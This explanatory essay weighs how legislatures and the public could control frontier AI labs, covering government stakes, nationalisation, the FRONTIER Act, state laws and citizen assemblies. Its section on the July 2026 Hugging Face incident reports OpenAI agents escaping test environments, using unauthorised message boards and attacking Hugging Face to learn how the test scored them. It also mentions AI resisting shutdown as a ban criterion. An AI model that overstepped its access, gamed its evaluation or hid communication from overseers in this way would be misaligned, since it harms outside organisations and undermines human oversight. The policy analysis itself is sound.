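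Public models could change the first decision, what to build, more than any law regulating private labs could. Schneier and Sanders would have public labs aim at useful AI instead of AGI, and a legislature that paid for such a lab could insist on this. But OpenAI could still pursue AGI. Public models would also give people less to judge private labs by than the Tennessee Valley Authority gave them to judge private utilities. A household could see from the Authority's prices that its own electricity was too expensive, but a customer who compares the public model Apertus with ChatGPT learns something about price and quality and almost nothing about whether OpenAI's next training run is dangerous.

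Money and speed are the main practical obstacles. Schneier and Sanders put the research budget that Congress oversees at $200 billion a year, for every field from medicine to weapons. Anthropic alone has committed more than four times that sum to future purchases and leases. Schneier and Sanders also point out that a frontier model loses its value within months, when a better one appears. NASA's launch centre began estimating its needs almost two years before the money arrived, and an AI lab on that timetable would be buying chips for a model that was already obsolete. A public lab could avoid this race by building smaller models for schools, courts or hospitals, but it would then put less pressure on the frontier labs.

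### The Genesis Mission

The US government's largest current effort of this kind is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. He told the Energy Department to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data, and to use both to train AI models for research in fields such as energy, materials and biology. The mission is therefore closer to public research infrastructure than to a state-run AGI project, although Trump compared it with the Manhattan Project in the order.

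An executive order can direct a department but cannot fund it, and the Genesis order made its tasks subject to congressional appropriations. Congress had already given the department $150 million in July 2025 to prepare scientific data and develop AI models with industry, a tiny fraction of what the largest technology companies were spending.

The order requires the energy secretary to report each year on the mission's progress to the president, but not to Congress. Congressional committees can still summon the secretary and cut the department's budget, as they could with NASA. But they did not choose the mission's aim, and a later president could change or end the mission with another order. The department also relies on private companies, and within a month it had signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others. The public owns the laboratories and data in this arrangement,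 but not the most capable models.

### What Intel's shareholders in Washington can decide

In August 2025 the US government became one of the largest shareholders in Intel. It paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 percent of the chipmaker and received no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

Most of the money for the government's Intel shares came from grants that Congress had approved in 2022 to encourage chip factories in the United States. The administration used the unpaid part of Intel's grants to buy the shares, so Congress never voted on whether the government should own part of Intel. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board in most cases. If the board proposed closing a factory and the other shareholders were evenly split, the government would normally vote its 9.9 percent for the closure, even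 if the public opposed it.

Taxpayers do gain if Intel does well, but at first they could gain only through the share price, because Intel had suspended its dividend the year before. Trump seems to have liked the result, and said in May 2026 that he should have asked for a larger stake (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure*).

Of the five decisions, the government bought partial control over the fourth. It can also influence Intel as a customer, regulator and source of subsidies, but it had those powers before it owned any shares.

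Canada attached more conditions to its investment of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto company that develops AI models. The government will pay in stages, and Cohere must report regularly on the jobs and investment it creates in Canada. Evan Solomon, the minister responsible, said this gave Canadians "a seat at the table to control and build this technology", according to BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake in Canadian tech*. The staged payments probably give Canada more influence than the shares do, because the government can withhold the next payment. None of the known conditions concern the safety of Cohere's models.

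### Five percent or fifty

OpenAI has offered the public a stake similar to the government's stake in Intel. In April 2026, it proposed a public wealth fund that would hold assets tied to the growth of AI companies and distribute the gains. In July, the Financial Times reported that Altman had suggested giving the government 5 percent of OpenAI, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's last valuation. According to Avcioglu, Altman imagined that Anthropic, Google and Meta would each give a similar share to a government fund.

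For OpenAI, that would come to about $125 per American. The shares would give the public hardly any power, even if they carried votes, because OpenAI's Foundation and Anthropic's trust and founders would still choose those companies' directors.

Trump has praised the idea but not committed to it. In June he called public stakes in the labs "a beautiful thing" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). When TIME asked him again in the autumn, he said "I might". The other companies had not publicly agreed to take part, and a source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had held no such talks with the administration. OpenAI's wealth fund is still a proposal.

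Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take ten times as much and to use its votes. His bill would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on large AI companies, payable in shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) puts the threshold at $200 million in annual sales. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders) would require some companies to separate their AI business from the rest before they pay. It also appears to tax shares issued later, including those given to employees, which would prevent the companies from diluting the public's holding.

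A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would choose its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, also from his office, Sanders says he wants the government to have as many seats on each company's board as the other owners.

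With half the votes, the commission could block a decision but not force one through. It might be able to stop the release of a dangerous model, but it would need some private directors to agree before it could make OpenAI work on something other than an automated AI researcher. Half the shares also may not carry half the votes. If the government took half of Anthropic's Class A shares, it would have about 25 percent of the general votes, so the law would have to override the company's charter to give the government equal power.

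The promised payments also conflict with the promise of public control. Columbia Gorge News reports that the fund could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. At $1,000 each, paying 340 million people would cost $340 billion a year, or about 5 percent of a $7 trillion fund. But Anthropic, for one, does not expect to pay dividends soon, so the fund might have to sell shares to raise the cash. If it sold 5 percent of its holding every year, a 50 percent stake would shrink to about 30 percent in ten years, and the public would lose its veto.

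Schneier and Nathan Sanders share the senator's goals but fear that ownership would turn the government into an advocate for the companies. A government that owned half the industry would lose money whenever it delayed a model or enforced a rule. They cite Norway's oil-funded sovereign wealth fund, which has not made the oil companies it invests in noticeably greener. Norway is a weak example in one respect, because its fund usually owns a small part of each company and could not dictate policy. Their general point is stronger. If the shares in a $7 trillion fund fell by 10 percent after a safety ruling, the loss would be about $2,000 for every American, and people would complain to politicians. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest without owning any of the companies' shares.

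They would prefer to tax the companies, for example on the electricity their data centres use, and to pursue safety through regulation and public models. A tax on profits would give the government some of the same incentive, since its revenue would also fall when the companies' profits fell. Energy taxes would create that incentive less directly.

Other critics think the plan would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. Roytburg (2026), in *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan would make ‘George Orwell*, reports that former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg also objected to Trump's version. Bloomberg's reference to Orwell recalls Thierer's worry about officials controlling what people read. That worry applies more to voting shares than to the passive shares Trump bought in Intel.

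In June 2026, CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* described the bill as unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

### A veto or a majority

A government can obtain control without owning half of a company. A golden share gives it a veto over specified decisions, whatever the size of its stake. The United States obtained one in June 2025 as a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. The president can now stop U.S. Steel from moving its headquarters, closing certain plants early or transferring production abroad. A few months after the deal, the administration reportedly used these rights to keep a mill in Illinois running.

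A golden share in an AI lab could let the government veto decisions such as starting a training run above a certain size, giving a model control over its successor's development, or moving the company overseas. A controlling stake would go further, because the government could appoint the managers and tell them what to do.

| Decision | Stake like Intel's | Golden share | Controlling stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
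| What to build | No say | Can block a listed project but cannot choose another | Can choose the company's aim |
| How much to spend | No say | Can block listed sales or closures | Can set the budget |
| How to do it safely | No say as a shareholder | Can block training or release if the terms include them | Can order safeguards and replace managers |
| Who benefits | Gains if the share price rises | No gain from the veto itself | Receives most of the profit, or can forgo it for a public purpose |
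| When to stop | No say | Can refuse the next model if the terms allow it | Can stop the company, though not its rivals |

For safety, a well-written golden share looks like better value. It would cost little, and the government would have no money at risk when it used the veto. A serious weakness is that its drafters must foresee which decisions will be dangerous. For example, a veto over "releases" would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from a model that OpenAI had not released.

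Public control also depends on who holds the veto. The president holds the veto over U.S. Steel and can use or ignore it without asking Congress. Congress could pass a law that gave an AI veto to an independent board and required the board to publish its reasons. Without such a law, a golden share would move a decision from a company's chief executive to the president, who is elected.

Saudi Arabia shows that a state can hold a controlling stake in an AI company without giving the public control. Its sovereign wealth fund is keeping 51 percent of Humain, the state-backed AI company, while the oil company Saudi Aramco takes the other 49 percent, according to Daily Sabah's *Saudi Aramco takes 49% stake in state-backed AI company Humain*. The state also controls Aramco, so it can make all five decisions about Humain. However, Saudis do not elect a national legislature that could question or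 replace the people who make those decisions.

### The call to take over the labs

The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for the United States to take the AI companies from their owners in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on 30 October. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that the owners cannot be trusted with it. He notes that Anthropic's own draft bill would have regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. He adds that outsiders cannot see into the labs, so they cannot tell whether warnings of extinction are sincere or a way to raise the share price.

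Many readers thought Ackerman wanted a bailout. Three days later, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. A reader had told him that France paid owners large sums when it nationalised industries in the 1980s, and he rejected that model. He sees the question as one of sovereignty and proposes using the Defense Production Act to confiscate the companies.

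The law is a serious obstacle to this plan. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Buying Anthropic at its offer price and OpenAI at its March 2026 valuation would cost about $2 trillion, or fifteen years of spending at Apollo's share of today's economy. The Defense Production Act would not let the government avoid paying. Its original powers to requisition property lapsed in 1953, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Ackerman's plan would therefore almost certainly need a new law. That makes it harder to carry out but more democratic, since Congress would have to vote on it openly.

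In August 2026 Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed that, if investors abandoned OpenAI and Anthropic and their price fell, the government should take them over and run them as national laboratories under congressional oversight. Local or regional utilities would operate the data centres. Executives and investors would receive no golden parachute, and researchers would accept civil service pay or leave. So far investors have kept putting money in, as Anthropic's record share sale showed.

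The researchers might well leave, since Google, Meta and xAI would still be free to hire them. The government would own the two labs' models and contracts, but it could lose much of the knowledge needed to run the models safely. Nationalising every frontier lab would solve that problem within the country, but it would also create the single project that critics of concentrated power worry about.

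Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, has said that nationalisation may be necessary, according to Mint's *Palantir’s Karp joins Altman, Amodei, Musk in calling for AI guardrails*. But he also accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of welcoming state involvement so that the government will take over their legal liabilities, for instance to the writers whose work they used without permission. Il Foglio quotes his prediction that many of Palantir's clients will sue the labs "unless a process of nationalisation takes place". Karp is not neutral, because Palantir sells software to governments and competes with the labs for some of that business. Still, a legislature that nationalised the labs would have to decide who pays their debts and damages, and if it were careless it could give the owners the bailout that Ackerman wants to avoid.

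Ackerman warns that AI is becoming part of the national security state, but nationalisation would give that state the models outright. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms as a private company, and it could not have done so if it had been nationalised. Any limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons would then have depended on what Congress had written into the law nationalising it.

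## Which laws and inspections could make private labs answer to legislatures?

By December 2026, laws in Europe and California required frontier labs to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. No American law required a lab to get permission before training a model, and a bill that would let the Commerce Department halt a dangerous model was still in a House committee. Outside inspection of American labs depended largely on the labs' own promises.

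Laws could give public bodies five powers over private labs, similar to those Congress and NASA had over Apollo: to approve work before it starts, require regular reports, send in outside inspectors, investigate accidents, and stop work.

### Permission to start

Under the EU's AI Act, a company must tell the European Commission within two weeks when the training compute of a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), the level at which the law presumes a "systemic risk". The company must then test the model and reduce the risks, but it does not have to wait for approval. These duties apply to models that companies offer on the European market, so it is doubtful how far they cover a model that a lab keeps for its own use. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also let labs train models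 without prior approval.

The most detailed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. It sorts developers into three tiers by the compute they use and by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
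| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside assessor for continuous review |

A large developer would need a current registration to develop or run a frontier model. The form requires only names, addresses, major owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing a lab that fills it in correctly and pays the fee. The penalty for not registering would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. Unlike NASA, a lab would only have to confirm its details each year.

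Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed something closer to a licence in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release, and hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. They would need permission to sell a model but could still build one without it.

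Only a few proposals would let Congress decide what the labs may build. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the proposal's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents showed in July that they could enter secured systems without permission. The ban might therefore apply to systems much less capable than what most people call superintelligence, depending on how many criteria a model had to meet.

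### Regular reports

SB 53 applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, which makes it less dangerous to give tips like the one that led Senator Mondale to the Phillips report.

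New York will require reports within 72 hours and can fine a company $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety law, SB 315, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office groups it with the other two.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's revenue, about $69 billion a year at the third-quarter rate, 3 percent would be roughly $2 billion, or about 2,000 times California's maximum for one violation.

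The FRONTIER Act would give labs across the country 72 hours to report incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Congress would receive a yearly report on the incidents from January 2028, but the Under Secretary would first have to anonymise and aggregate the information. Members could learn how many incidents had occurred, but not which companies had caused them. Committees could still demand the original reports, but they would need to know what to ask for. The law required NASA to keep Congress fully informed, but the bill would not require this of the labs or the Commerce Department.

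### Inspection by outsiders

The European Commission can demand documents from a provider and evaluate a model, either directly or by appointing independent experts. SB 53's rule on outside assessors is weaker, because it only requires developers to explain how they use them.

The FRONTIER Act would require every large developer to hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own framework. A very large developer would also need an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether the framework was good enough. The organization could see unredacted records and would report at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.

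The lab would still choose and pay its assessor, which might not want to lose a valuable client. The bill tries to limit this by requiring assessors to prove they are independent of the industry, and by letting the Under Secretary revoke their licences if models they approved turn out to be unsafe. Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office would report on the market every year. But the bill would protect assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct.

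The standard that assessors would apply raises a problem of legitimacy because it requires a political judgement. Under the bill, a lab has done enough about catastrophic risk if a model's expected benefits outweigh it. An engineer can estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but deciding how many lives to risk for faster medical research is a political question. The bill would leave much of that judgement to a private firm hired by the lab, under rules from an unelected official. In Cambridge, by contrast, the residents' board advised on genetic research and the elected council decided.

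An inspectorate also needs staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, is largely right, because the bill mentions creating the Under Secretary's post only in its list of definitions. The commerce secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without the Senate's consent, and the bill provides no general budget for the office. Senate negotiators have discussed a more direct approach, in which the Commerce Department could send government auditors to test companies' products, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Ya Libnan.

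### What happened after the Hugging Face break-in

The attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026 tested how well American institutions could investigate an AI accident. It happened during cybersecurity evaluations that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company used only internally.

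Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and disclosed it on 16 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from a talk OpenAI gave in August. After an internal investigation, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learnt that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July.

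OpenAI then investigated itself and chose the outsiders who would check some of its work. It engaged the security company CrowdStrike and two nonprofits that study AI risks, METR and Redwood Research. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood published 91 pages of their own. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

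Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood, the outside reviewers, to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Three researchers spent six days at the company, and METR accepted no payment, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). The researchers found that about 700 of more than 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them. But the agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, before the period under review, and their access to OpenAI's own systems continued after it. The review did not establish when OpenAI first knew about the agents' behaviour, which a legislature would most need to know to judge the company's managers.

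House members asked OpenAI to supply internal logs by 24 August, and the company supplied only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). Casar objected that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release". His party was in the minority, so it could not issue a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents or testify.

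Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry on 9 September. He sent Altman 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October, as CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports. He complained that the outside researchers had been unable to query the model involved in 95 percent of the attack activity. Hawley belonged to the majority, but his letter was only a request. To compel an answer, a committee must issue a subpoena, and a company that defies one risks prosecution or a lawsuit.

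NASA also investigated itself after the Apollo 1 fire, but senators questioned its leaders within weeks. NASA needed the senators' support for its next budget, while OpenAI needed nothing from Hawley's subcommittee. The fire led Congress to pass a law on outside safety advice, but five months after the attack on Hugging Face, it had passed no law in response.

### Would a reporting law have helped?

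California's reporting duty was already in force in July, but it may not have applied. SB 53 counts the loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but it exempts evaluations designed to produce that behaviour. Lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test was such an evaluation.

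The FRONTIER Act's definition is broader because it would count any loss of control, and the reporting duty would cover models that a lab uses only internally. A developer would have 72 hours to report after learning enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. If the server crash of 4 July gave OpenAI enough evidence, its report would have been due on 7 July, the day it resumed testing and four days before the attack began. But if the clock started when OpenAI realised that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, about 20 July, the report would have come no earlier than the company's public statement. The law's benefit depends on how early a lab admits to itself that it has lost control, and on whether a regulator can later show that the lab should have known.

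Australia opened an inquiry into a breach of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, which the government had learnt of only months after it happened. During such a delay, a government cannot warn patients or protect its systems. American reporting laws would not necessarily solve this problem for other countries. Under the FRONTIER Act, a lab would send its 72-hour report to the Commerce Department, and states' attorneys general could ask for copies. The bill does not expressly require a lab to tell a foreign government or the organisation that its model attacked.

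### Power to stop

The EU can require a company to restrict a general-purpose model on the European market, withdraw it or recall it, and can fine a company that refuses. An American lab would lose many customers this way but could continue training the model in the United States.

The FRONTIER Act would allow the commerce secretary to suspend a model's development, internal use or release, in these steps:

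1. The secretary makes a preliminary finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The provisional order lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, where the secretary must show that the evidence supports the order.
3. If the danger continues, the secretary can issue a final order for 90 days, and renew it only with a new finding.
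4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

A company that disobeyed could pay up to $10 million a day, or $3.65 billion a year. That is about 5 percent of Anthropic's revenue at the rate above, so a rich company might consider it worth paying. The criminal penalty would probably deter managers more, since anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

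A catastrophic risk means a serious chance that a model will contribute to killing or badly injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face probably fell far short of that threshold. The secretary could not use this power against a lab that had repeatedly lost control of its agents unless that history was evidence that something much worse was likely.

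The bill would also prevent any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Two members of Congress said that the Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic's models in June because of their advanced cyber capabilities, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. If the bill became law, the department would have to give written reasons for any restriction based on imminent catastrophic risk, defend it at a hearing and inform Congress within three days. That would make the power easier to supervise, although Congress would only be told of the decision. An order to stop would lapse unless the secretary renewed it, which is the reverse of Apollo's default.

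Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security a similar power, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Lieu introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but it might not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

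### Can any of this become law?

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Like Sanders's wealth fund bill, the FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January unless it passes first.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. President Trump has said that existing powers over technology companies are adequate, which suggests that he might veto new rules. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win over about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the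 Senate. They could issue subpoenas without the president's consent.

State legislatures could act sooner, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop them from putting new duties on AI developers in risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that an earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years, and that Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs a campaign group, objected that it would turn the floor set by the states into "a federal ceiling". The clause in the July bill has no end date.

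In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, thinks one national standard would be fairer to small companies, which struggle most with conflicting state rules. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, replies that states need to respond as the technology changes, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". A dangerous model is equally dangerous in Utah and New York, so a single strong national law makes sense in principle. But Congress has yet to pass one, and a federal limit on how strict state rules can be would take power away from the legislatures that have.

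Trahan seems to have accepted much of this criticism. On 19 November she released an outline, but not the full text, of a new bill that would override only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would also add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

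### Promises the labs have made

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside the labs, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Two days later, Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown and called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

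An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner who works inside a lab with continuing access to its models and records. This arrangement would be a clear improvement on the six-day review at OpenAI, since an evaluator who was there in May might have noticed the message boards. But a lab that invites an evaluator can limit or end the evaluator's access, whereas NASA chose the inspectors it sent to its contractors.

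On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and the government cannot enforce it in court. Public promises can still have some legal force, because federal law forbids companies to deceive customers, and a listed company such as Anthropic can face lawsuits if it misleads investors. But these laws don't prevent a company from changing its policy and announcing the change.

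OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wanted federal oversight before they planned their own Standards Authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that they now intend to go ahead without federal oversight and hope to launch the body by early 2027. Their model is FINRA, the regulator of American stockbrokers, and government oversight is an essential part of it. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties. Labs could presumably leave the Standards Authority if they disliked its decisions.

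### Do these rules protect the largest firms?

Meta and Nvidia object that the Standards Authority would shield the biggest labs. The head of Cohere has also raised the fear of a cartel, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over more revenue, and they may ask for rules they already meet. If they also write the standards, they can define safe development to match their existing practices.

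Supporters of the FRONTIER Act reply that its heaviest duties fall on those same large companies. Rep. Jay Obernolte said in his office's statement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, that the bill concentrates on the biggest developers and the most advanced models. The bill's thresholds support his claim. A company needs an annual audit only if it has spent $1 billion on AI in three years, and a company that spends that much can presumably afford an auditor. Most start-ups would have no duties under the bill.

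This answers the objection to the bill better than the objection to the Standards Authority, whose founders would regulate their competitors. The thresholds could also exempt too much, because the Under Secretary could raise them but not lower them. If researchers learnt to build equally capable models with less compute, a small company could develop a dangerous one without being covered by the law.

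### What rests on law and what is missing

| Function | Congress and Apollo | Law in force, December 2026 | Promised by the labs | Proposed in Congress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permission to start | Annual authorisation and money | None; the EU requires notice | None | Registration; testing before release; a ban on superintelligence |
| Regular reports | Duty to keep Congress informed | EU and California; New York from January 2027 | None to Congress | 72-hour reports to the Commerce Department |
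| Inspection | NASA's inspectors in factories | EU can evaluate models | Embedded evaluators; outside auditors | Licensed assessors; government auditors |
| Investigation | Hearings and subpoenas | Hearings and subpoenas | Reviews by outsiders whom the lab selects | Extra assessments after an incident |
| Power to stop | Refusal of next year's money | EU can remove a model from its market; US export controls | Temporary pauses | Emergency orders |

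Reporting requirements have the firmest legal basis, but the reports go to regulators, not legislatures. Congress already has the legal power to investigate, but has so far mostly sent letters. Inspections inside American labs still rely heavily on the labs' cooperation.

Nobody in the United States can refuse a lab permission to begin a training run, and no permanent body investigates AI accidents the way the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. A new House caucus plans to assess AI incidents by drawing on its members' contacts in industry and intelligence, according to Lau and colleagues, but those contacts can decline to talk. Senator Chris Van Hollen has backed a joint committee on AI. If Congress gave it the powers of the old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the committee could require labs to report to it directly and could examine their secrets. Van Hollen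 lost the contest to lead the Senate Democrats to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer has not taken a position on the idea.

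## Can citizens take part directly in decisions about AGI?

Citizens can take part directly, but so far companies have asked them only how AI systems should behave, and nobody has been required to follow their answers. In polls, large majorities want slower development and stricter rules, though it is less clear whether they want AGI at all. An assembly of people chosen by lot could study that question in depth. Its answer would matter only if a legislature had promised beforehand to reply to it, vote on it or put it to a referendum.

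### The complaint that nobody asked

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders told a Washington forum that the public had "virtually no input" into AI, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Émile Torres, a critic of the industry, complains in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked people whether they wanted chatbots.

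Sigal Samuel, a journalist at Vox, argued in 2024 that a few executives have no right to choose AGI for the rest of the world. She applies an old Roman principle, that everyone should decide what affects everyone, to a technology whose own builders say it might kill everyone. She also answers three objections to her argument.

One argument is that people have already agreed to the development of AGI by using AI products. ChatGPT had 100 million active users within two months of its launch. Samuel replies that consent has to be informed, and that few users know much about the downsides of these systems, such as how much electricity they use. Some people also use AI only because they fear falling behind at work. And people can want a translation program without wanting a machine that outperforms humans at everything.

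That last reply is the strongest, because it would hold even if every customer were well informed and willing. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos that fits this reply. Half of respondents thought AI was good for them personally, but 57 percent thought it was bad for society, so at least 7 percent believed both. Someone in that group could use a chatbot every day and still vote against AGI.

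Another objection is that the public knows too little. Samuel accepts that voters should not write the technical rules, but thinks they can say whether government should enforce safety standards before a disaster or only punish companies afterwards, and whether some kinds of AI should exist at all. These political questions overlap with technical ones, because whether AGI is worth having depends partly on how likely it is to go wrong, and experts disagree about that. Citizens would need time to question those experts, as the Cambridge residents' board did in 1976.

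She answers the objection that nobody can stop technology by pointing out that scientists have not cloned human beings, although they might have tried. The example shows that restraint is possible, but no industry had staked hundreds of billions of dollars on human cloning.

### Lovely's challenge to Amodei

Axios reported that other AI executives were attacking a view held inside Anthropic, that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Dario Amodei called it absurd to attribute this view to him, and said he had always wanted "legitimate democratic processes" to govern AI. In November 2026 the journalist Garrison Lovely replied in his newsletter, Obsolete, that any such process would start by deciding whether to build the technology, and that Amodei had already decided this for everybody else. Lovely argues that companies ask people how they would adjust the technology,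 then choose for themselves whether to use the answers.

Lovely quotes several of Amodei's statements. In a February interview, Amodei suggested that representative government might one day have input into Claude's constitution, the document setting out how Anthropic's model should behave. He would not do this now "because the legislative process is so slow". In September he wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI. When a CBS interviewer asked whether he would give the technology to the government, he answered that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company. He preferred some kind of joint oversight by several elected governments, which he thought would take years to arrange.

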